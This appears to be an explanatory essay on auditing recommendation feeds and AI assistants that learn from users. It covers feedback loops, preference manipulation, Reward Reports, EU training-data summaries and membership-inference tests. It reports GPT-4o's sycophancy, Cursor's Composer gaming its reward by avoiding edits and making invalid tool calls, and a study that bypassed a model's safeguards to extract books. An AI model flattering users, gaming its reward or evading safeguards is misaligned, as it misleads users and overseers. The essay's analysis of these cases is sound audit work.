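# Auditing what learning systems learn from and how they adapt to individual users

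## Systems that learn from their users, and the questions an audit must answer

A learning system is a deployed system whose behaviour changes with data from its use. In recommendation feeds, advertising systems and AI assistants, for example, the operator collects records of how people use the system, and those records change what it shows or says next. An auditor of such a system states a question or a standard, gathers evidence on how the system behaves, and reports it in enough detail for others to check. Learning systems are harder to audit than most software because their users change while the system does, and the system may cause some of that change.

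### How three familiar systems learn

A video feed is the simplest case. *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (TikTok, 2023) lists what the feed draws on: the videos a user likes or shares, the accounts she follows, her comments, details of the videos such as captions and sounds, and, with less weight, her language, country and device. Finishing a longer video counts for more than living in the same country as its creator. A new user who picks no categories of interest gets a general feed of popular videos, which TikTok starts to tailor based on her first likes, comments and replays. Someone who watches three bread-baking videos to the end can therefore expect more of them, even if she never told TikTok that she is interested in baking.

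A feedback signal is anything users do or say that the system treats as evidence of success. An update loop is the path from a feedback signal to a change in the system, and how long one pass takes matters a good deal.

Advertising systems usually work with rarer signals. Suppose a man looks at hiking boots on a shop's website, and the shop reports the visit to an advertising company. For each advertisement it could show him, the company's system estimates the chance that he will click or buy, and combines that estimate with what the advertiser is willing to pay. The next morning, an advertisement for the boots appears beside the news he is reading. If he clicks, the click is added to the training data and the estimates rise for people with similar histories, though they fall if he and others like him keep ignoring the boots. These signals mostly measure the advertiser's success, and the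 man may or may not benefit from it.

An AI assistant can learn in two different ways. One leaves the underlying model unchanged. For example, a user tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian, and when she asks for meal ideas some weeks later, none contain meat. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, uses a similar example. A background process goes through many past chats, writes up what seems worth remembering about the user, and revises these notes over time, so that a trip she is going to take becomes a trip she took.

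But the same user may also press the thumbs-down button under an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such ratings can be used in training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Her rating has a tiny effect, through a signal of that kind, on the answers everybody gets.

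What a system learns can therefore sit in three places:

- **Model weights** are the numbers inside the model that produces the output. A change there can affect every user, and nobody can simply read off the numbers whose clicks brought it about.
- **A learned reward or ranking model** also consists of weights, but its job is to score. In a feed or an advertising system, the ranking model scores the candidates and the winners appear on the screen. In an assistant, a reward model typically scores answers during training, so users never meet it, although it has shaped the answers they read.
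- **A memory or profile** concerns one user: the videos she watched, the shops she visited, a summary of her chats. It lets the system treat her differently from other people because of her own data, which is what "adaptation" or "personalisation" means.

Deleting data from one of these stores does not necessarily delete it from the others. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and turning memory off does not delete past chats. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use chats from a personal account to improve its models. An auditor who finds an empty profile therefore cannot conclude that the system learned nothing from that user.

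### Who carries out an audit

Internal auditors work for the company that runs the system and can in principle see its code, logs and training data. Commissioned auditors are outsiders whom the company hires to work within a scope it has agreed to. For example, the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026 will have outside cybersecurity experts audit and certify its data privacy and security programme, according to the announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of its investors. The certification will cover data protection but not how the feed affects the people who watch it.

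The company does not pay independent auditors, who often have no more access than an ordinary user. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and three colleagues, all at Northeastern University, studied how much control TikTok's users have over their feeds. They point out that the feed starts with inferences from implicit signals, such as how long a person watches a video, whereas other social media services have new users start by choosing whom to follow.

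Access alone does not make an audit good, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found that it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including the thumbs signal. I think the general lesson for auditors is that a fault users enjoy can pass the test when their approval is used both to train the model and to judge the training, as it was here.

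### Why a fixed algorithm is the wrong object

The usual definition of an audit assumes that the audited system does not change. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 published audits, quotes a definition from the computer scientists Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which describes an algorithmic audit as the "collection and analysis of outcomes from a fixed algorithm or defined model" and adds that a population of mock users can reveal problematic patterns. Their own audit tested whether facial recognition did worse on women with darker skin. The definition suits that case well because the same photographs give the same error rates each time, and people's faces do not change in response to the software.

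Neither half of this holds for a learning system. TikTok says its staff continually adjust the feed's models and reassess its factors and weights. Some changes are larger. Fortune (2026) reported that the new joint venture would "retrain" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the venture had released little further information and no timeline. A researcher who measured the American feed in late 2025 and again in late 2026 could not be sure that both measurements were of the same system.

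Some update loops are much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains Composer, its AI model for programming. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into reward signals, and calculates new weights. It then runs a set of tests on the updated model and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. One pass takes about five hours, so a two-week audit could span dozens of versions.

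An auditor with inside access can save one version of the system and test it. This is worth doing and yields sound findings about that version. But the saved version no longer learns from its users, so the test leaves out the process by which users and the system affect each other.

Mock users have a similar limit. A scripted account can show how a feed responds to someone who finishes every baking video, but it has no tastes, so it can't show how the feed affects a person who has them. Bandy's review excluded nine papers because they studied how people experience an algorithm, which made them studies of human rather than machine behaviour. That boundary is reasonable for a survey of audits, but a learning system later trains on what its users do, so the boundary separates two parts of what an audit of such a system must examine.

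### Learned, changed or taught

*The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin of University College London, describes the central difficulty. Ashton and Franklin argue that when a system learns repeatedly from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned something about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in the way its objective rewards.

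In January, the user with the baking videos sees two of them in every ten videos in her feed, and she watches both. By June she sees eight in every ten and watches all eight. Her viewing log could be the same under three different explanations. She may have loved baking all along, and the feed took five months to reflect it. She may have become interested in March, when a friend gave her a sourdough starter. Or several hundred baking videos may have given her a taste for baking that she would not otherwise have had.

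A preference is how a person ranks options, as distinct from what she does with the options in front of her. A constraint is anything else that limits her behaviour, such as price, attention, self-control, where her friends are, and above all the menu, the set of options on her screen at one moment. In the example, she watched every baking video on offer in both months, so the menu alone could explain why her viewing quadrupled, without any change in her preferences. She may also have been trying to influence her recommendations. TikTok tells its users that following an account or pressing "Not Interested" affects later recommendations, and a person who knows this can respond to today's video in a way meant to change tomorrow's feed.

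Composer is a real example of how a number could mislead in this way. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to people's code. It was not penalized for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor's staff noticed the pattern and changed the reward. Someone who saw only the usage figures might have concluded that programmers had come to want more discussion and less code.

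More behavioural data alone will not show what a user prefers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour without assumptions about what she ought to do. A man who scrolls until two in the morning may prefer videos to sleep, or he may prefer sleep and fail to act on that preference. Asking him helps somewhat, but people do not always report their preferences accurately, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

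The three explanations can also be true of the same person at different times, because behaviour and preference cause each other. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes first. Our baker might leave a few videos playing out of inertia, come to like them, and then seek them out. The feed would then correctly learn a preference that it helped to produce.

In a later paper of the same year, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin give two reasons to take the possibility of teaching seriously. A system that maximises engagement has an incentive to change what its users prefer, and a system that predicts its users can do so better if they become more predictable. The demonstrations they cite for the second are simulations, which make the mechanism credible but do not show that any particular deployed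 feed works this way. Finding out whether one does is a large part of the reason for auditing it.

To say how much a system has changed someone, an auditor needs a comparison. A preference shift is a change over time in what a person would choose from the same menu under the same constraints. A system-induced shift is the part of that change that would not have happened without the system, or under some stated alternative to it. Suppose that, from the same test menu, our user would pick baking three times in ten in January and six times in ten in June. If she would have reached five with no feed, the feed accounts for one of the three extra picks. If she would have reached four with a feed of randomly chosen videos, her actual feed accounts for two. Both answers are correct, so a figure for "the effect of the feed" means little until the auditor names the alternative. Ashton and Franklin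 discuss proposals for both comparisons, one based on a hypothetical user who never encountered the system and another that treats the shifts under random recommendations as natural.

### The questions in order

An audit of a learning system has five questions to answer, and it is risky to skip ahead:

1. **What does the system learn from?** This covers its data sources, its feedback signals and its update loops, whether the operator's account of them is accurate, and whether the objective rewards changing the user.
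2. **How does it adapt?** The same request, or the same first hour of viewing, may lead to different results for different people.
3. **Did behaviour change because preferences changed?** A different menu, a higher price or an attempt to steer the feed can produce the same record.
4. **Did the system cause that?** People's tastes move for many reasons, and the answer depends on the alternative chosen for comparison.
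5. **Does the user endorse it?** Causes do not settle this one.

An auditor who skips to the fourth question may conclude that a feed changed a user's taste when it only changed the options it gave her. If the auditor starts with the fifth, the user may be asked whether she welcomes a change that never happened.

The last two questions also tend to get confused because "genuine" has two meanings. A genuine change of preference can mean one that the system did not cause, or one that the user endorses given her meta-preferences (what she would like herself to like). The two often coincide, but not always. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes it were otherwise, for fear of missing out on a whole cuisine. If a recipe feed changed that author's taste, the system would have caused a change that the author welcomed. Someone else might pick up a betting habit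 from a colleague and regret it, with no recommendation system involved. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis cannot by itself separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Approval cannot replace causal analysis either, since a person may be happy with a taste that her feed gave her and quite sure that she developed it on her own.

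## Recording what the system learns from and what each signal changes

An audit of a learning system starts with a table that has one row for every source of data that can change the system. In a large company, the facts for a single row may be split among the engineers who log clicks, the lawyers who wrote the terms of service and the team that trains the model, so somebody has to bring them together. The table below explains each column, listed here as a row, using an invented entry for finished videos in a feed like the one with the baking videos.

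| Column | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who or what generates the data | Viewers, by watching |
| Consent | What those people agreed to, and whether they can refuse | Terms of service; a viewer can refuse only by leaving |
| Signal | What the operator takes the data to mean | A finished video counts as a liked one |
| Update | What changes: weights, a reward or ranking model, one user's memory | The ranking model and the viewer's profile |
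| Frequency | How long one pass of the update loop takes | Profile: seconds; ranking model: a day |
| Reversal | Who can undo the change, and how completely | The viewer can clear her profile; only engineers can restore an older ranking model |
| Side effects | What staff watch besides the signal itself | Complaints, viewing after midnight |

The signal entry needs the most care because it records an interpretation. When the log shows that a video played to the end, the operator assumes that the viewer liked it, but the viewer may have fallen asleep. An empty side-effects entry is also a finding, because it means that nobody is looking for ways the feed could improve by its own measure while getting worse in other respects.

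### What datasheets and model cards cover

Developers already have two common formats for documenting datasets and models. A datasheet explains why and how developers collected a dataset, what it contains and what biases it may have. A model card describes a model's performance, intended use and limitations. However, *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies which found that such documents are often inconsistent or incomplete, and that organisations give their staff little incentive to write them.

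*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have a model card, and that the median card is roughly 238 words long. Research reviewed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the cards focus on the model's details, training data and intended use, and cover limitations and evaluation poorly. These figures concern openly shared models and are little evidence of what the operator of a large feed documents internally.

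Even a better model card would describe only one version of a system. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that writing a new card for each version would not be enough. One update can undo what an earlier one did to limit harm, which is hard to see when each card treats its version separately. Cards also leave out why the designers chose a particular way of learning, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. The interface that outsiders use can also stay the same while the model behind it changes.

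### Reward Reports, part by part

Their alternative, the Reward Report, documents what a system optimises and how that changes over time. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect more of a numerical reward, but Gilbert and colleagues intend it for any system that its operator keeps retraining. The operator fills in six parts:

1. **System details.** The operator names the organisation responsible, a contact, and the period during which this particular reward is in use.
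2. **Optimisation intent.** The designers state the goal and justify learning from data over a fixed, hand-written rule. They list the measures that count towards the reward, those they use only for tuning, and those they merely watch, such as differences between demographic groups. For the last kind they explain why they left them out of the reward. They also list known failures, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.
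3. **Institutional interface.** Here they record whose job the system takes over, whose interests it affects, whether it explains its decisions and how a person can contest one.
4. **Implementation.** This is the longest part. The designers explain how they built the reward and weighted its terms, how they measure each term, what biases the measurement may have, which data they filter or discard, and how often they retrain each component and why.
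5. **Evaluation.** They give the results of tests before launch and judge how far those results support conclusions about the system in use.
6. **System maintenance.** They set a date for the next revision, name events that would force an earlier one, and keep a changelog of what they altered, when, and what they had learned.

The inventory is narrower than the Reward Report. It expands the questions about data in the report's fourth part and includes entries for consent and reversal for every source, whereas the Reward Report has one general question about contesting decisions and none specifically about consent.

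A distinction between three kinds of feedback explains why the report needs revising. With control feedback, the system reacts to what it observes while its rule for reacting stays the same, as when a chatbot chooses its next words from the conversation so far. With behaviour feedback, data from use changes the rule, for example through retraining. Exogenous feedback happens when the world around the system changes in response to it in ways the designers' specification does not cover. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent so many drivers along a short cut that it clogged. No designer can list all such effects before launch, so an accurate description of the system's surroundings may become wrong within months.

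One of their examples, a sketch of a traffic-control system on a Californian freeway, shows what a changelog can hold. In it, the designers find that the stretch of road they plan for is too short, consult the state's transport department and lengthen it from 500 to 800 metres. A later reader can see the old assumption, the new one and the reason for the change.

With help from the developers, Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve through users' feedback. The entry on measurement is blank. Under maintenance, they state that Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and under data, they raise the question of how it would weigh users' ratings against labels from paid workers. These gaps are among the more useful results, although a blank could also mean that whoever filled in the form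 skipped a question.

The same report gives reason to doubt the ratings. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest model's messages and marked about 1% as off-topic. If people rate only the best and worst answers, the training data contains little information about the ordinary ones. The pre-launch tests had other weaknesses. Paid workers held conversations of just 15 messages and were less inclined than real users to call a reply rude.

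### Recording what people advised

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a log of deliberate consultations with clinicians, regulators, users and others. Before consulting anyone, developers record the state of the data, models and measures. For each consultation, they record whom they asked and why, what they showed that person, what the person said, which updates they considered, and how each update affected the measures. A final summary describes the system after all the updates.

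In one of their examples, users' comments led the developers of a large streaming platform to add a "like" button, after which the click-through rate rose. The log records why they added the button. But each press of the button is also a feedback signal, and the log has no standard place for what those presses update or who can reverse the result. That information belongs in the inventory, which would list the button but not the people who asked for it. An auditor would want both documents, and the Reward Report for the objective that connects them.

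There is little evidence that companies use these documents. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners and obtained three logs from industry projects, all without a final summary because the projects were still under way. The practitioners expected the logs to help with audits, and one described a technical team that had lost track of which versions it was comparing in A/B tests. Two thought that chasing colleagues for entries might be a nuisance. The Reward Reports website has a template and a contributor guide but lists no company that has adopted the format. No company appears to have published either kind of document as a routine record of a product in use.

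Some developers may keep similar records privately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for each new version, listing the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, which suggests that not all of them already do. For now, an auditor will probably have to compile the inventory herself, from interviews if she has inside access and from company posts if she does not.

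### Two real loops

The next table lists what the two assistants from the previous section learned from and what each signal changed. It is based on posts by Jackson and colleagues on Cursor's training of Composer and by OpenAI on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. "Not stated" means the post does not give the information.

| Data source | Producer | Consent | Signal | Update | Frequency | Reversal | Side effects watched |
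|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer: responses to its work | Programmers | Not stated | Rewards drawn from their responses and from the model's edits | Weights | About five hours | Cursor can withhold a new version | Editing rate, test scores |
| Composer: tool calls | The model, working in a programmer's project | Not stated | An invalid call counts against the model | Weights | About five hours | Cursor can withhold a new version | Not stated |
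| GPT-4o: ratings | ChatGPT users | Not stated | Thumbs-up is good, thumbs-down is bad | Weights, through a new reward signal | Per update; five major ones in about a year | OpenAI can restore an older version | No test for sycophancy before launch |
| GPT-4o: memory | ChatGPT users | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-4o: "fresher data" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

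The row for memory is nearly empty because OpenAI says only that it wanted to "better incorporate" memory. This could mean that the model learned to make better use of the notes it holds about each user, or that the notes themselves were used in training. The difference matters because training on the notes would affect everybody.

### Composer: short loops and discarded failures

Cursor uses a five-hour cycle because its training method works best on data that the current model produced, and older data fits less well after each update. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that the loop for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, takes only one and a half to two hours, and that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

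In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins and do not say whether the first two measures were also used in the reward. If they were, the test partly just confirms that training improved the measures it targeted.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, multiplying them (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. In that case, the acceptance rate rose almost entirely because Tab left out suggestions that people would have rejected, which helps programmers but is different from writing better code.

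Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. Composer makes "tool calls" to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every training example in which a call was invalid. The model therefore wasn't penalized for failing a task if it had made an invalid call, and training made invalid calls more likely on tasks that the model would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In the other case, described in the previous section, the model put off risky edits by asking questions.

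A written record could have exposed both faults in advance. The Reward Report includes a question about whether the designers discard any data, and an honest answer would have raised the issue of what happens if the model can influence which examples are discarded. An entry on how Cursor computed the reward would have shown that a bad edit was penalized and a question was not. A careful reader could have predicted from this that the model would edit less, though hardly how much less. Cursor detected the fall in editing through monitoring, and the side-effects column is meant for this kind of finding.

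Its tests before each release are a weaker safeguard against surprises. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company's main benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. These tasks are more realistic than most public tests, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used ones. However, engineers at an AI company may work differently from their customers, and no test suite covers tricks that nobody has anticipated.

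The technical report also shows that staff revise the reward by hand. During training, for example, Composer 2 began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor occasionally adds new rewards when such habits appear. An inventory of the signals that doesn't date these changes would soon describe an objective that Cursor no longer uses.

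Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. This is plausible for programming, where programmers tend to see bad code fail. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. An auditor can't assume that the reward does capture this and has to check.

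Even a complete inventory would leave out what happens to the programmers, such as whether edits stay in the code because they are better or because people have grown tired of correcting them. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. These would add rows to the inventory where employees would produce the data but their employer might give the consent.

### GPT-4o: a signal on both sides of the test

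The changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update had each looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. (The test of the objective covers why optimising for approval can reward influence over the user.) Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

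OpenAI's checks missed this because none of them measured it. Offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was researching how models mirror people and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but had not made that work part of the launch process. The A/B test looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and a model that flattered people could do well on all three.

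Filling in the row for ratings before the launch would have revealed two problems. The side-effects entry would have been empty, even though staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The row would also have shown that thumbs ratings were used both in training and in the A/B test. A Reward Report would have required the designers to explain how they weighted the terms of the reward, so when they added a new term they would have had to consider which of the old ones now counted for less.

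The record would not have shown how strongly the changes would act together. Barker and colleagues advise developers to try updates separately where possible to see what each one does. That is good advice, but it was not enough here, because only a test of the combined model for sycophancy could have shown the combined effect. A record also leaves the launch decision to the developer, and OpenAI launched the model despite knowing about its expert testers' doubts.

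After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat faults in behaviour as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It admitted that it had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and that its release notes contained too little information. An outsider therefore could not have filled in the row at the time. OpenAI made these promises within a week of starting the rollback, and a later launch that it stopped would be better evidence that it kept them.

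### Frozen weights in a changing system

OpenAI's first remedy was to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each chat. This changed ChatGPT's behavior without changing the model's weights. So even when an operator truthfully describes a model as "frozen", meaning that its weights are fixed, its behavior can still change in several other ways.

Memory is the most important of these for an audit. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents a shared store of short written rules without changing the models' weights. The agents handled simulated banking customers in 97 tasks, attempting each one four times. After every conversation, an agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. With only this feedback, the success rate of Mistral Large,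 a model whose weights anyone can download, rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without such a memory. When the agent also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the agent without memory.

These gains are probably larger than most companies would see. The experiment repeated the same tasks, the feedback was always correct, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. But the experiment shows that a system can learn from use without changes to its weights, and this has two consequences for the inventory.

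First, what a system learns can outlast its model. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it read rules written by Mistral Large. An operator who replaces the model but keeps the stored rules may keep much of what the old system learned.

This store also serves every agent connected to it, so one customer's correction can change how an agent treats the next customer. ChatGPT's notes about a user, by contrast, affect only that user. Software also merges similar rules in the store, removes stale ones and derives new ones that no agent wrote. As a result, it may be impossible to tell whose feedback produced a rule, or to remove one person's contribution.

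"Frozen" can also refer to only part of the weights. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) kept a language model fixed and attached an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Each night, the adapter was trained to imitate the attempts that a judge had accepted that day. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database the agent was supposed to change, so they thanked it for work it had not done. Across 97 two-week runs of a different task, shopping, models trained on a higher share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). The models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, but the problem would arise wherever people rate work they cannot check. The signal entry should therefore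 record what the person could see when she reacted.

Every row also needs a version and a date, which outsiders can rarely supply. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores nine companies that sell access to their models on how well they disclose changes after release, including changes to system prompts, safety filters and retrieval that do not alter the weights. On average, the companies earned 44.4% of the available points. Only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general product name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. None of the companies publishes enough for an outsider to match an answer to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence, and the companies may well keep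 better records internally. An auditor without access to those records can date her own observations, but she cannot tell which updates came between them.

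## Checking the declared data sources against the system

An inventory of data sources consists mostly of the operator's own claims about which data went into the system and which did not. For example, an AI company may declare that it trains its assistant on users' chats but excludes those of users who have opted out. An outsider cannot tell from the assistant's answers whether either claim is true, so the auditor starts with the company's declaration and then looks for traces of the data in the model.

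### What the EU asks companies to declare

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the training data when they put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form, which covers every stage of training. It asks for:

- the amount of each kind of content, in three broad bands (for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion)
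- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of the public data of their kind
- whether the company licensed data or obtained private datasets from others
- the names of its crawlers, the programs that download web pages, and the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken
- whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products
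- which AI models generated synthetic data for the training.

The questions about users are the most relevant to a learning system, but they are very coarse. A company answers two yes-or-no questions, describes the relevant products in general terms and says whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It does not have to say how many people's data it used, whether it learned from their messages or their ratings, or how it handled people who refused. The form excludes data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. It also excludes material that the model only reads while answering, unless the model "actively learns" from it, so a company would probably not have to report an assistant's notes about a user.

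A company that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference. An update loop as fast as Composer's would complete nearly 900 passes in six months. The company may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of its size estimates. The duty applies only to general-purpose models, and a video feed's ranking model normally isn't one.

The European Commission presents the lack of detail as a compromise to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission says the office will not check whether a company used specific content.

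### How companies have filled in the form

Large developers were slow to comply. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Tech Policy Press found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and by the start of September the Commission had sent more than 30 companies requests for information on safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

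AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers with open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them.

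OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places all four kinds of content in the top size band. An auditor learns little from this, because Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters is in the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the version. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of domains. For licensed data, it ticks neither yes nor no and adds a box marked "Other".

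The answers about users are harder to interpret. OpenAI ticks "no" for interactions with the model and "yes" for data from its other products, and explains that it "may use" interactions in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to people's settings. This probably means that nobody outside the company had used Astra before its release, and that OpenAI counted conversations with earlier models as data from other products. Someone who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI had used no conversations at all. OpenAI also applies the summary to all later releases of Astra. If it trains one of those on conversations with Astra, the "no" will become false unless OpenAI updates it.

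AIAL's grades don't show whether a developer's answers about its data sources are true. The lab assesses each document against 242 questions, and AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave the user-data section of an earlier OpenAI summary 100 out of 100 for correctness. But the lab reached that score by examining the document, not the training data.

### The tests and the access they need

Most tests of a claim about training data use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Training tends to raise the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the texts it was trained on. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities for a text that the auditor supplies, so auditors cannot run several of these tests unless the company cooperates.

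| Test | Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this record in the training data? | The model's probabilities; for stronger versions, similar data and the computing power to train comparison models |
| Extraction | Can the model reproduce a long text it could only have learned? | Ordinary use of the model |
| User-level provenance | Did the company train on this person's writing? | Probabilities or ranked next words, samples of the person's writing and comparison models |
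| Dataset inference | Did the company train on this collection? | Probabilities, the collection, and comparable texts that the company never had |
| Canaries | Did planted texts reach the training data? | A way to plant them before training, and probabilities afterwards |
| Proof of training data | Did this data produce these weights? | The data, code, saved versions of the model and computing power |

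### One record at a time

In membership inference, an auditor gives the model a record, such as one chat message, and measures the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability is unusually high, the auditor infers that the record was in the training data.

"Unusually" is hard to define because a common message like "Thanks, see you tomorrow" will look familiar to any model, whether or not the company trained on it. The auditor would need to know how the message would have scored on a model trained without it, but the company has not trained such a model. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this their main objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). Without that comparison, an auditor cannot show how often the test would wrongly implicate a company that had not trained on the message.

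To test whether a model was trained on particular texts, researchers have often compared suspected training texts with texts written after the model's training ended. The later texts weren't in the training data, but they also mention newer people and events, so the test may detect when a text was written instead of whether the model was trained on it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues compared texts from the same sources, using open models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings, the attacks, which try to identify training texts, barely did better than guessing. Duan and colleagues point out that these models see a vast amount of text, mostly only a few times, and that texts inside and outside the training data overlap heavily. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for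 Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found that simple methods that didn't use the model did better than the published attacks on commonly used datasets.

Someone who can train many models with and without the record can make a fair comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), with models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked better than chance, but under realistic conditions a random training text scored higher than a random outside text less than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). That result may matter to someone studying privacy across a whole dataset, but a score from such an attack is weak evidence that a company ignored one user's opt-out.

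Extraction can give much stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several pages that nobody could guess, it must have learned them somewhere. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce some books almost word for word after they bypassed its safeguards. From GPT-4.1, they obtained only about 4% of the first Harry Potter book before the model refused to continue. The refusal may have hidden what the model had learned, so the low figure does not show that OpenAI used less of the book. Reproducing a book also does not show which copy a company trained on. Extraction is poorly suited to checking for an ordinary user's chats, because a model is much less likely to memorise a message that appeared once in its training data than a famous novel with copies all over the web.

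### A person's writing or a whole collection

Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a text from the training data beats a comparable outside text 52% of the time. One comparison is almost worthless, but with 10,000 independent comparisons, the expected result is four standard deviations above chance.

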